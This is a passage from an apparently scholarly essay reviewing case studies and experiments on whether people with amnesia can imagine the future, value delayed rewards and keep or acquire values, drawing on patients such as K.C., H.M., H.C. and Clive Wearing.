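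All these accounts leave open whether imagination depends on memory or both depend on something else. In *Eliminating episodic memory?*, Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll (2024) describe how many psychologists have come to favour the second explanation. Addis, for example, now treats remembering and imagining as two products of a single system that simulates events. On that view, a patient who loses both abilities has lost that system, and he doesn't fail to imagine because he lacks memories. Andonovski and colleagues think the evidence still favours some processes that serve memory alone. Either way, the frequent loss of both abilities together supports the premise less strongly than it first appears to. Better evidence would come from people who have lost one ability and kept the other.

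### Jon and H.C.

Some people with developmental amnesia seem to have imagined future experiences. Jon was born at 26 weeks and had severe breathing problems in his first weeks. As an adult, he had an IQ of 114, but both his hippocampi were only about half the normal volume, and he could rarely describe in detail what he had done earlier the same day. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, gave him the 2007 test. He scored 42.8 out of 60 for richness, close to the healthy average of 45.1. His scenes were spatially coherent, and only his sensory details were somewhat sparse. A man of similar age and IQ whose amnesia began in adulthood had scored 20.3.

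Jon said that picturing things did not come naturally to him. He had "worked on it a lot over the years", and he described starting from one point and filling in the details. He rarely bothered to do it in daily life. P01, by contrast, said that a scene appeared at once and that he could move around in it. The two men had similar brain damage and similar scores, but they may have achieved those scores in different ways.

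H.C. is a more disputed case. She was born prematurely and has lost about 45 per cent of the volume of each hippocampus. In 2010 Kwan and colleagues reported that she was impaired at imagining her future. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem tested her again when she was 22, this time with sentence-long prompts (*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, 2011). Her descriptions scored 47.5 for richness, against an average of 48.1 for 14 healthy women. She convincingly described a circus, although she had no memory of going to one.

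To check whether the scoring explained the disagreement, Hurley and colleagues rescored the three personal future events H.C. had imagined, using the method of Kwan's group. She still did not differ significantly from the healthy women. They attributed the earlier result to the testing conditions. Kwan's group had given her single words and told her to place each event within a certain period, in the middle of a longer test of her memory for past events, which is a lot for someone with amnesia to keep track of. But the new result does not rule out an impairment. H.C. produced about 28 relevant details per future event, while the healthy women averaged 37, and a comparison between one person and 14 others can easily miss a moderate impairment.

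Hurley and colleagues doubt that H.C. visualises the scenes she describes. Unlike the healthy women, she could not explain how she had come up with them. People with developmental amnesia have relied on general knowledge all their lives, and H.C. may have used it to work out what a circus or a weekend would contain, without visualising anything. She rated her scenes as vivid, but if she has never visualised a scene, she has nothing to compare them with.

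This may be true, but it makes the premise harder to test. If a low score shows that a patient cannot imagine the future and a high score shows only that she knows a lot about circuses, no score could count against the claim that imagination requires episodic memory. A fairer conclusion is that H.C. and Jon can think about specific future events in considerable detail, though they may do it in an unusual way. The detail may matter most to someone making a decision about next Christmas. Neither patient is a perfect counterexample. Jon, for instance, can recollect a few events from his life, though it would be surprising if those memories supplied everything he needed for ten different scenes.

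### Facts about the future

D.B. could discuss the world's future, which suggested that factual thinking about the future survives when imagination fails. Race, Keane and Verfaellie (2012), in *Losing Sight of the Future*, suspected that the comparison was unfair, because tests of personal future thinking usually ask patients to describe events in detail, whereas D.B.'s test of public issues only required him to list them. They therefore asked eight amnesic patients and 12 healthy people both to list public issues and to describe them in detail. One question was about the American presidential election of 2032. Participants had to name the three most important foreign policy or defence issues that the candidates would debate, then choose one and explain why it would matter and how it would affect people's lives.

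The patients listed about as many issues as the healthy people. Raters who did not know which answers came from patients judged that both groups were describing the future and not just the present. But the patients' explanations contained significantly less detail. The patients had the same trouble explaining public issues from the years when they were growing up, even though most scored normally on standard tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. The split between personal and public futures is therefore less sharp than D.B.'s case suggested. Patients with hippocampal damage can know that something will probably happen and still struggle to elaborate on it, whether or not it concerns them personally.

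These results are about public affairs, so they do not prove that patients know what lies ahead in their own lives. Patients vary in how much they know about this. K.C. could not say what he would do the next day, and HCM's expectations were years out of date, whereas H.C. was studying for a culinary degree when Hurley and colleagues tested her. Patients still know a fact about their future if it follows from general knowledge, such as that they will grow old, or if they learned it before the injury and it is still true. They are much more likely to forget a dentist's appointment made last week.

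A more modest version of the premise is still defensible. People who lose their episodic memory as adults usually imagine their futures in much less detail than other people, and the most severely affected may imagine nothing at all. But they often still know facts about the future. A man who cannot picture himself at 70 may know that he will need money then, and he could save for that reason alone if knowing this is enough to make him care.

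## Whether people who cannot imagine the future still value it

Someone who saves for old age gives up money now to have money later. Psychologists measure how readily people make that trade by asking them to choose, for example, between $80 today and $100 in a year. Most people want extra money for waiting, and the longer the wait, the more they want. This drop in a reward's present value as the wait grows is called temporal discounting.

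A common formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply she discounts. Suppose the reward is $100 in 12 months and k is 0.05 per month. Its present value is then 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 12), or $62.50, so she would take $70 today instead but turn down $55. If k is 0.5, the same $100 is worth about $14 to her, and she would give it up for a $20 note. On this formula the early part of a wait costs more than the later part. At a k of 0.05, the first year takes $37.50 off the value of the $100, and the second year takes off only another $17.

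If people must imagine a future outcome to value it, someone who cannot imagine the future should place no value on money he has to wait for. His k would be enormous, and he would take $1 today over $2,000 next month. Craver and colleagues considered another possibility, that people with amnesia live outside time and so ignore delays. Such a person's k would be zero, and he would always choose the larger sum, even if it came ten years later. Most people, by contrast, will wait for a reward if it is large enough, but they become less willing as the delay grows.

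### K.C.'s choices

Kwan and colleagues gave K.C. choices of this kind in studies published in 2012 and 2013. The later rewards were a hypothetical $100 or $2,000, delayed by up to ten years. At each of seven delays, the computer first offered a choice between the later amount and half that amount immediately, such as $2,000 in a year or $1,000 now. If the participant preferred to wait, the immediate offer rose to $1,500; if not, it fell to $500. Each further adjustment was half the size of the last. After six choices, the computer could estimate the immediate amount that the person valued as much as $2,000 in a year.

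K.C.'s answers produced an ordinary discounting curve for both amounts, well within the range of 18 healthy people. He gave up smaller sums to get larger ones later, and he took the length of the wait into account. Craver and colleagues also describe the choices of three other patients in the 2013 study, D.G., D.A. and H.C., as indistinguishable from those of healthy people. H.C. is the woman with developmental amnesia who could describe a circus she had no memory of visiting.

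Unlike K.C., H.C. never had decades of normal memory, so her choices also suggest that people can come to value later rewards without normal memory. However, she may be able to imagine future events in her own way.

Kwan's thesis compared K.C., D.A., D.G. and three other patients with 20 healthy people. In willingness to wait for a reward, K.C. ranked at the 50th percentile when the reward was $100 and at the 63rd when it was $2,000. S.N., whose amnesia followed a stroke in the thalamus, ranked lowest of the six for the smaller reward, at about the 26th percentile, which is still unremarkable. All six patients also responded to risk much as healthy people do when they chose between certain and risky rewards, though Kwan had thought that people who disregard the future might gamble more.

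Kwan then asked the patients how they had decided. D.A., who had worked in finance, said he had estimated inflation and interest rates. D.G. had wondered whether he could wait that long. K.C. and three others said they relied on a "gut feeling". When Kwan asked K.C. what he would do with the money, he could not imagine any way to spend it and kept saying he supposed he would "put it in the bank". None of the patients reported imagining a future event without being prompted. These interviews were informal, and Kwan added them only partway through the study, so they cannot show whether healthy people decide differently.

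K.C.'s answer about the bank is a good reason to reject the premise that people must imagine the future to value it. He knew that money is useful, and that was apparently enough to make it worth waiting for. A defender of the premise could not explain his choices by a fixed rule, such as refusing any immediate offer below a certain amount, because he accepted less money now as the delay grew. He could have been relying on a more flexible habit from before his accident, but that habit would then have let him value future money without imagining the future.

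### Dread and regret

Money is an unusually abstract reward. A patient might know what $2,000 is worth and still be unmoved by the prospect of feeling bad later. Two experiments tested choices that some researchers attribute to anticipating such feelings.

People usually discount delayed losses less than delayed gains. Someone might take $80 today instead of $100 next year, yet prefer paying $95 today to paying $100 next year. A leading explanation is that people expect to dread a payment while they wait for it. The psychologists Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter suggested in 2020 that taking this dread into account depends on episodic future thinking. If they are right, people with amnesia should treat delayed losses more like delayed gains.

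In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) tested this prediction with six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people. The participants chose between gaining some money now and gaining $100 after a delay of one day to five years. In a separate task, they chose between losing some money now and losing $100 later. The immediate loss could be as much as $150, in case anyone would pay extra to get a loss over with.

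Both groups discounted losses less than gains, by a similar amount. Five of the six patients and five of the 14 healthy people were willing to pay more than $100 immediately to avoid losing $100 later, at one or more of the delays. One patient would pay as much as $115, and one healthy person would pay $145. Patt and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the patients were weighing how unpleasant the wait would be, and suggested that general self-knowledge could be enough for this. A woman who knows that she hates waiting for bad news can act on that without imagining the wait. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dread affects choices only through imagined scenes.

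The patients were also more averse to losses in general. When the researchers offered an even chance of gaining $100 or losing some other amount, the healthy people were willing to risk about $62 on average and the patients only about $33. The researchers had not predicted this. The wording may explain it, since the possible loss always came last in the question and the patients may have given too much weight to what they had just read.

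The other experiment concerned regret. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern in people's choices that violates standard theories of rational choice. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. But when both chances are a quarter as large, most people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The two preferences are inconsistent. If u(x) is how much a person values winning x dollars, and winning nothing has a value of zero, then preferring the certain $3,000 implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

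Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that people make these choices because they anticipate regret. Someone who turns down a certain $3,000 and then wins nothing will blame himself. He has less reason to do so in the second case, because he would probably have won nothing anyway. They predicted that a person who felt no regret would choose consistently. On their theory, anticipating regret changes the choice, so someone who cannot anticipate it should also choose consistently.

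Craver, Cova and colleagues (2014), in *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*, tested K.C. and 12 healthy people with choices between hypothetical investments. In one, participants chose between a certain gain of $10,000 and a 90 per cent chance of $15,000. In the matching choice, they chose between a 10 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 9 per cent chance of $15,000. K.C., who took the test twice, preferred the certain gain 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the healthy people. When both gains were unlikely, he chose the more probable one 50 per cent of the time, compared with their 41.7 per cent. Both rates fell by about 42 percentage points. When the choices involved losses, K.C. showed the usual reverse pattern. He preferred a gamble to a certain loss, and this preference disappeared when both losses were unlikely.

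K.C. said he would be angry at himself if his mother gave him money for clothes and he gambled it away. But he denied imagining himself losing money during the test, and said he chose the better deal or simply went for the money. His choices therefore count against Loomes and Sugden's explanation, at least if anticipating regret means imagining it.

It is less clear what they show about his regard for the future. In their other 2014 paper, Craver and colleagues listed this result among their evidence that K.C. was not stuck in time, because his choices were consistent with sensitivity to future regret. But the simplest explanation of the pattern is that people give certainty extra weight when they judge probabilities, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. If so, K.C. could have chosen as he did without caring about the future at all. The discounting studies are much better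 evidence that he did care, because in those he had to weigh the delay itself.

His scores on the Zimbardo Time Perspective Inventory, a questionnaire about attitudes to time, also fit this conclusion. K.C.'s very low score for hedonism might have reflected the change in his personality after the accident. But D.G., D.A. and H.C. also scored at or below the low end of the healthy range on both hedonism and fatalism. All four reported that they did not live for the moment, although one might expect them to.

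### Whether imagining a reward makes people wait longer

Imagination could still help people wait, even if they can value the future without it. Pascal Boyer suggested in 2008 that imagining the future restrains short-sighted choices. But Luhmann and colleagues argued the same year that people who imagine a delayed reward also imagine the unpleasant wait, which should instead make them want the money sooner.

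Experiments with healthy people support Boyer. Peters and Büchel (2010) and Benoit and colleagues (2011) found that people discount later rewards less steeply if they first imagine an event at the time when the reward would arrive. Remembering the past has a much less reliable effect. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) had people write about events they remembered and recall them before choosing. In the first experiment, this reduced discounting on one common measure but not on another, and in the second it had no significant effect compared with a counting task. It seems to help if the scene is about the future, since bringing any vivid scene to mind is apparently not enough.

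Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie tested whether imagining the future would also help people with amnesia. They asked participants to imagine, for example, spending $54 at a bar in a month's time. Healthy people became more willing to wait, but the patients' choices did not change. When they were not asked to imagine anything, the patients discounted normally. In a letter published the same year, *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus in Intertemporal Choice?* (2015), the researchers added that the patients had mostly described specific events, as instructed, but with very little detail. Among the healthy people, those who described more sights and sounds changed their choices more.

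The patients valued later rewards as much as other people did, but they could not use an imagined evening out to resist taking the money now, which looks like a real loss of ability.

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2015) obtained a different result in *Cueing the Personal Future to Reduce Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*. They had each participant name a real or plausible plan, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, for each delay in the task. Participants could consult calendars and electronic devices, and S.N.'s mother supplied some of his events. Before choosing, each person imagined the event that matched the delay. For most of the patients, the effect of these cues fell within the healthy range.

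Kwan's thesis gives results for each patient. The table compares these with how well the same patients could imagine their futures, first when Kwan gave them single words and then when she used personal prompts. All figures are percentile ranks relative to healthy people.

| Patient | Imagined detail, single words | Imagined detail, personal prompts | Effect of cues on willingness to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
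| K.C. | below 1st | not tested | 5th |
| D.A. | 4th to 5th | 5th to 6th | 18th |
| D.G. | below 1st | below 1st | 73rd to 75th |
| L.D. | 18th to 19th | 61st to 63rd | 30th to 32nd |
| B.L. | 7th to 8th | 12th to 13th | 88th to 90th |
| S.N. | 2nd | 5th to 6th | 27th to 30th |

A patient could rank within the normal range in the last column without having benefited from the cues, because healthy people varied a great deal and a few became less willing to wait after them. Kwan identified D.G. and B.L. as the clearest cases of benefit. K.C., the patient with the most complete loss of episodic memory, showed the weakest effect.

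D.G. is the most informative of the six patients. His descriptions of future events were among the poorest, even with personal prompts, yet the cues affected his choices more than they affected those of most healthy people. This suggests that a cue can work without producing a detailed scene. L.D., who imagined his future best, gained less from the cues than D.G. did. Six patients are too few, however, to establish that imagination makes no difference.

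The cues most likely work through facts the patient knows. A man who reads "granddaughter's birthday party" knows that he has a granddaughter, that he loves her and that presents cost money, and he can use this knowledge without picturing the party. Kwan thought this might explain why her result conflicted with Palombo's. Palombo's standard scenarios asked people to imagine spending an exact sum in a bar or a theatre, which had little connection to what a particular patient knew about his own life. Kwan's cues were more personal and her instructions were looser. Her cue also stayed at the top of the screen while the patient chose, so he did not have to keep the event in mind.

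Palombo and colleagues accepted this possibility but pointed out that Kwan's group had not recorded what the patients were thinking when they saw the cues. If the explanation is right, those patients should have been thinking mostly of general facts rather than particular scenes. Kwan also noted that K.C. and D.A., who benefited least, had the most widespread brain damage. Differences between patients could therefore explain part of the disagreement, although the two groups of patients were broadly similar.

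A later experiment by Palombo's group supports the idea that facts can help. In 2016 they asked participants to list things they would buy with the later reward, a task that relies more on general knowledge than on imagining a scene. When the list was out of sight during the choice, healthy people became more willing to wait, but the patients became less willing. When the list stayed in view, the patients also became more willing to wait. Patt and colleagues cite this benefit as evidence that factual thinking about the future can guide patients' decisions. The patients could evidently think of reasons to wait, but they may have had trouble keeping those reasons connected to the later reward when they couldn't see the list.

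### Damage to the frontal lobe

If amnesia leaves discounting intact, some other part of the brain must help people value later rewards. One candidate is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people compare rewards. Some researchers have linked damage there to unusually steep discounting, though not every study has found this link.

Healthy people usually discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex altered this effect of size, but imagining future events still influenced the patients' choices. By contrast, people with amnesia in the Palombo experiment discounted normally but gained nothing from imagining the reward. The comparison suggests that valuing a later reward and imagining it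 depend on partly different brain systems. Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that thinking about the future involves several abilities, and that parts of this frontal area may help people orient themselves towards future events.

By contrast, *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, reports that in people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, worse episodic memory and worse future thinking are associated with steeper discounting. These conditions can affect many parts of the brain, so the memory loss and the steep discounting may have separate causes. K.C. discounted normally, although his brain damage was also widespread.

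### Rats, photographs and real waiting

Findings in rats are harder to reconcile with K.C.'s results. In several experiments, rats with hippocampal damage became more impulsive, choosing a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount later. If human patients behaved this way, the premise would look much stronger.

But a rat has to live through each delay and learn from experience what its choices bring, whereas K.C. only had to say whether he would prefer $2,000 in a year. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, therefore designed a task in which people really waited. Seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people chose between seeing an attractive nature photograph at once, partly hidden behind black lines, and seeing all of it after a delay of 1 to 25 seconds. The researchers adjusted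 the session length so that nobody could finish sooner by choosing not to wait.

The patients again chose as healthy people did when the reward was hypothetical money, but they were more willing to wait when it was a photograph. As the delays grew, the healthy people increasingly settled for a partly hidden picture, while the patients tended to keep waiting for the whole one. For 13 of the 16 healthy people, but only two of the seven patients, some delay in the experiment was long enough to halve the value of the full picture. The patients enjoyed the photographs about as much as the healthy people did, so a difference in enjoyment probably does not explain the result.

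The patients were therefore closer to someone who ignores time than to someone who considers only the present, although longer delays still made them slightly less willing to wait. In a later paper, Patt and colleagues suggested that the patients may have had trouble registering how the experience of waiting changed as the wait grew longer. If so, the hippocampus helps people learn what a wait is like, but they can draw on existing knowledge when a choice describes the delay in words.

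The animal evidence is also more mixed than the experiments on impulsive rats suggest. A 2020 study found that animals with impaired hippocampal function kept waiting for larger rewards even as the delay increased, much as the patients did. A 2015 study found that such animals were as patient as normal but had difficulty learning which choice led to which reward and delay. Hippocampal damage can therefore disturb choices about real waiting in more than one way, only some of which look like indifference to the future.

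### What the choices leave out

All of these studies are small because the hippocampal damage they require is rare. The same people also often take part in several experiments. All six patients in the study of delayed losses had taken part in the photograph study too. With groups of this size, Patt and colleagues could expect to detect only large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Studies this small could miss it if patients were somewhat more impatient than healthy people. This is a bigger problem for any claim that memory loss has no effect on patience than for the claim that imagination is necessary, which one clear exception is enough to refute.

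Single sessions can also mislead. In the photograph study, one patient at first chose $1 immediately over $100 the next day. That result alone would have suggested that he cared only about the present, but he had not chosen this way in earlier studies. The researchers tested him again nine months to a year later and read the options aloud in case he was forgetting the instructions. This time his answers varied with the options. Two other patients had failed many of the simple checks on whether they understood the photograph task, but they also did well when the researchers retested them with the same help.

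Nearly all the money in these experiments was imaginary, so the patients may only have been reporting what a sensible person would do. Studies of healthy people have mostly found similar discounting for real and hypothetical rewards, which is why researchers are comfortable with the method, but nobody has established that this holds for people with amnesia. In the photograph experiment, where the waiting and the rewards were real, the patients did behave differently, but they tended to wait too long.

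The larger limitation is that the experimenters put both rewards and the delay in front of the patient, who only had to compare them. K.C. could choose $2,000 in a year over a smaller sum today without having to remember that he was waiting for it. Such patients have more trouble with tasks that require them to learn the value of each option. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they fail to develop a preference for the better decks in a card-gambling game. Saving money in ordinary life also requires someone to think of saving in the first place and then leave the money alone for months.

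## Values, character and habits that outlast remembered events

People with amnesia could weigh later money against earlier money when offered both, but a lasting goal also has to survive when nobody is asking about it. Several patients kept their old values and some acquired new likings, though others failed at tasks that look similar. The successes conflict with the storage argument, which holds that a goal can survive only if the person remembers adopting it. If that were true, people who lost their memories of events would also lose the attachments and principles that grew out of them, and they could not acquire new ones from experiences they forgot within minutes.

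### Attachments and principles from before the injury

Clive Wearing married his second wife, Deborah, not long before encephalitis destroyed his memory in 1985. Oliver Sacks's essay "The Abyss" (2007) describes how Wearing greeted her with joy whenever she appeared, as if they had been apart for years, even if she had only just left the room. In her memoir *Forever Today* (2005), Deborah Wearing recalls coming home from visits to find that he had already forgotten them and had left messages on her answering machine begging her to come and see him.

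The messages are better evidence of lasting attachment than the greetings. A greeting could be a reaction to her face that lasted only while she was in the room. But Wearing missed her when he could not see her, so the attachment must have persisted between visits. He asked again because he could not remember that she had just been there.

Wearing could also still read a score, play the keyboard, sing and conduct a choir. Sacks writes that Wearing denied ever having played Bach's preludes and fugues and then played one. He could evidently play a piece without remembering that he had learned it, or even knowing that he knew it. These abilities are weaker evidence that he still valued music, because people can keep a skill and lose interest in using it. Sacks thought the playing was too expressive to be automatic, but that is one listener's judgement.

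H.M.'s conversation and behavior give some idea of his principles. He told a researcher he was glad that what Scoville had learned from him had helped other people. He also said that he had once dreamed of being a neurosurgeon but could not have become one because blood might spurt onto his glasses during an operation, and he might then miss his target and harm the patient. When he walked between buildings with the same researcher, he would cup her elbow to guide her along the pavement.

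These are anecdotes, and H.M. might have said he was glad to have helped only to be polite. His remark about the glasses is harder to dismiss as politeness, because he was explaining his choice of career and mentioned the patient's safety in passing. But he may still have remembered some events from his youth, and his principles might have depended on those memories.

K.C. remembered no events at all. His accident turned him from a boisterous man into a calm one, so he is a poor example of character surviving an injury. But his new manner lasted, and he could not have maintained it by remembering how he had behaved the day before.

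### Two ways to retain a value

A woman may retain a value in semantic memory, as a fact about herself. For example, she may know that she hates flying even if she can't recall a single flight. She may also retain the value without knowing it, in procedural memory, as a habit or conditioned response that makes her stomach tighten at the airport and leads her to turn back.

Knowing that she hates flying and having a conditioned response to it would look the same at the airport, but they should differ elsewhere. If she knows that she hates flying, she can say so at home and choose the train when offered both tickets. She can also apply the knowledge to something new, such as an invitation to go up in a balloon. A conditioned response needs a trigger and may not carry over from airports to balloons. The two should also differ if she learns that the "flight" is in a simulator that never leaves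 the ground. Her knowledge would no longer give her a reason to refuse, but her stomach might still tighten.

By these tests, Wearing's attachment to his wife was partly knowledge, because he could put it into words when she was not there. He could not say what he was able to play until he played it, so his music was mostly skill. H.M.'s hand on the researcher's elbow could have been pure habit, but it is hard to think of a habit that would explain his worry about blood on a surgeon's glasses. In healthy people, most values probably depend on both knowledge and skill or habit, which makes it difficult to tell the two apart without an injury.

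A person's knowledge of herself can also be out of date. Halilova (2019), in *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia*, recounts the case of K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose personality had changed. In 2003 Klein, Cosmides and Costabile asked her whether words such as "stubborn" described her. Her answers matched her daughter's description of her before the illness, but not the daughter's view of her at the time. K.R. still knew her earlier character, even though she now behaved differently.

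### What patients know about their own character

K.C.'s personality had changed too, so Endel Tulving could test whether K.C. knew his old character, his new one or neither. In a study published in 1993, Tulving asked K.C. to rate how well a list of trait words described him, and compared the answers with his mother's. K.C.'s answers described his personality since the accident. According to Halilova, he agreed with his family about as well as healthy people agree with theirs.

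K.C. can't have worked this out by looking back over his behaviour, because he remembered none of it. He may have slowly learned facts about his new self, just as he relearned the names of his co-workers, perhaps helped by what his family said about him. Or he may have answered without using stored facts. When Tulving asked about a trait such as being outgoing, K.C. might have considered whether a party appealed to him. In that case his ratings would show that his dispositions had lasted, but not that he had learned anything about them. Neither explanation requires him to remember an event, so both count against the storage argument.

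D.B., the man who could not imagine his own next birthday, also rated his personality much as his family did. Another patient, W.J., was a student who temporarily lost her memory of several months, including her first months at college, after a head injury. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom reported in 1996 that she could still describe what she had been like at college, and that her description changed little once her memories returned. This comparison did not depend on relatives' opinions. However, W.J. had lost far less memory than K.C. and could still remember most of her life.

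Amnesic patients find it harder than healthy people to give evidence for what they know about themselves. Grilli and Verfaellie (2015) asked eight amnesic patients and 12 healthy people to complete the sentence "I am ..." eight times, and then to explain their four most important answers. Both groups explained these mainly with facts, but the patients gave fewer. The patients were also less likely to include a personality trait among the four.

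Amnesia may also come with changes in character. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* reports that patients rated themselves lower than healthy people did on some measures of empathy. Because the patients might not have remembered how they usually reacted to others, the researchers also asked family members to rate them. These ratings largely agreed with the patients' own, though several were slightly lower, so the patients seem to have known themselves fairly well. Unless they were already less empathetic before their injuries, hippocampal damage may weaken a person's concern for others without abolishing it.

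### Skills, aversions and likings learned afterwards

Acquiring a new value from an event one immediately forgets is a harder test than keeping an old one. H.M. could acquire skills this way, and he retained his skill at mirror drawing almost a year after practising it. But a skill is not a value, because being able to trace a star in a mirror does not make a person want to do it.

Claparède's patient became wary of his hand after he pricked her with a hidden pin, but it is unclear how long her aversion lasted. In Hoerl's retelling, she pulled her hand back within minutes, whereas Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) write in *Emotion-based learning* that she refused to shake hands the next day. An aversion that lasted only a few minutes would be weak evidence about enduring goals.

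Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio obtained stronger evidence from a patient known as Boswell, who had lost both hippocampi and both amygdalas to a brain infection. They introduced him to people who played a "good", a "neutral" or a "bad" character. A week later he had no memory of any of them. The researchers then showed him photographs of them alongside strangers and asked him to pick the person he would like best. Turnbull and colleagues report that he chose the "good" character almost 80 per cent of the time and virtually never chose the "bad" one.

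Boswell's liking lasted a week, though he had no memory of the meetings that produced it. It was probably a conditioned response rather than knowledge, because he could tell the researchers nothing about the people he had met until he had to choose between faces. Boswell had no amygdalas, so his liking also suggests that H.M.'s muted emotions need not have prevented H.M. from forming likings of his own.

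People with amnesia can also come to like someone they have only heard about. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* describes an experiment in which Johnson, Kim and Risse showed two faces to patients with Korsakoff syndrome and told a story about each. One person had done noble things, such as saving a life, and the other bad things, such as abusing his wife. In three tests between two hours and 20 days later, the patients tended to prefer the good person, although they remembered very little of what they had heard about him.

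### Voting for a candidate whose views one has forgotten

Politics is a better test of whether new likings reflect a patient's own values, because people disagree about which candidates are good, whereas almost everyone would prefer a man who saves lives to a man who beats his wife. *Remembering and Voting* (Coronel, Duff and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people with amnesia could vote in line with their views after forgetting where the candidates stood.

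Researchers surveyed the political opinions of four people with severe anterograde amnesia, then showed them photographs of fictitious candidates and told them each candidate's positions on important issues. In every contest, one candidate's positions were closer to the patient's own. After a distracting task, the patients voted. They could not remember the candidates' positions, but they consistently voted for the candidates who shared their views.

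Jason Coronel proposed an explanation in *Voting without Remembering*, published in the American Journal of Political Science. In his account, a patient has a favourable emotional reaction when he reads that a candidate wants something he also wants. He soon forgets the position, but he still associates the feeling with the candidate's face and votes accordingly. Coronel compares this to having a bad feeling about someone without remembering why. Healthy voters may often do the same, since many Americans surveyed over 50 years remembered very little about where politicians stand.

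If Coronel is right, the patients' political values shaped how they felt about the candidates as they read about them, and that feeling was later enough to guide their votes. The values must also have been fairly stable, because the patients' survey answers predicted their votes. A value formed before an injury can therefore shape what a patient comes to like after it, even though he doesn't remember forming the value or applying it.

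The experiment included only four patients. They voted soon after reading about the candidates, so it does not show that the feeling would have lasted until a real election day. A feeling is also difficult to correct when a person cannot remember the reasons for it. If a candidate had changed his position on taxes, a healthy supporter could have realised that she had liked him for his old position, but the patients would have had to learn about him again from the beginning.

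### Where new learning fails

Most people with amnesia learn few new facts, which limits the values they can acquire. In 2000 H.M. looked at photographs of people who had been famous between the 1920s and the 1980s. Among those from the 1960s onwards, he named only John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan without help. When the researchers gave him initials and parts of names, he identified 18 of the 36 people he had missed but could not say when they had been famous or why. If a prompt brought back only Nelson Mandela's name, H.M. could hardly have come to admire him for what he had done.

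Decisions may also have less effect on what patients like. When healthy people choose between two things they rated about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. Lieberman and colleagues, however, reported in 2001 that people with amnesia showed the same change even for choices they had forgotten. This would be an ideal counterexample to the storage argument, since the patients would have kept a preference created by a decision they didn't remember making.

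But the result may have been a statistical artefact. Suppose a man slightly prefers one painting to another but gives them the same rating. He will probably choose the one he prefers, and if he rates them again, he will probably rate that one higher. It will then look as though choosing the painting made him like it more. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* corrected for this and found a real change only for choices that people remembered. The participants included 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment and moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus, whose memory problems were much milder than K.C.'s. So episodic memory seems to matter for one way of acquiring preferences.

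The best-known failures come from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists devised to study people with frontal lobe damage. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the rules. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. A card from deck A or B wins $100 on average, and a card from deck C or D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B carry $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. Players have to discover this for themselves. Most healthy players can say which decks are good by the 50th card, and they often have a feeling about them much earlier.

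In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) found that K.C. did not learn to favour the better decks and slightly preferred those with larger immediate wins. This preference probably does not mean that he cared only about the present, because his choices about delayed money were normal, and he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk on the Toronto Gambling Task, a game designed not to depend on conscious memory of earlier rounds. Most likely, he wanted to win as much as anyone else did but could not learn which decks would help him.

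Other patients have mostly failed as well. Turnbull and colleagues describe a study in which nine of 11 patients did no better than chance. The patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe or the basal forebrain, an area at the base of the frontal lobes. In another study, none of five patients with damage to both hippocampi came to prefer the better decks, even when they could draw cards without a pause, so the problem was not just that they forgot the last result between draws. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they had strong emotional skin responses before and after they drew cards, whereas people with frontal damage barely reacted. The wins and losses evidently affected them, but they did not learn which deck went with which result.

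S.L. was an exception. A stroke had left him profoundly amnesic, yet he played at least as well as healthy people in each of three weekly sessions. He recalled nothing of the earlier sessions and did not recognise the examiner. The researchers changed the pattern of rewards between sessions, so he could not have succeeded just by repeating an old habit. Mr A., who had Alzheimer's disease and very poor memory for recent events, also did better than chance over three weeks.

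The game may be difficult because its decks are inconsistent. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* points out that players must combine varied wins and losses into an overall judgement and disregard results that don't fit it. A good deck sometimes loses money, whereas Boswell's "good" character was always good to him. Patients also do well on some other complicated tasks, such as sorting cards by a rule they have to discover. Turnbull and colleagues suspect it helps that an examiner says "correct" or "incorrect" after every attempt.

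S.L.'s success shows that people can learn from mixed results without remembering them. But 14 of the 16 patients in the two group studies failed, as did K.C., so the damage that causes amnesia usually seems to make this kind of learning very difficult. That is a serious handicap in ordinary life, where few people are as consistent as Boswell's companions. A man with amnesia might learn to avoid a neighbour who is always rude but never learn to be wary of one who is usually charming and occasionally cheats him.

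### Growing up without episodic memory

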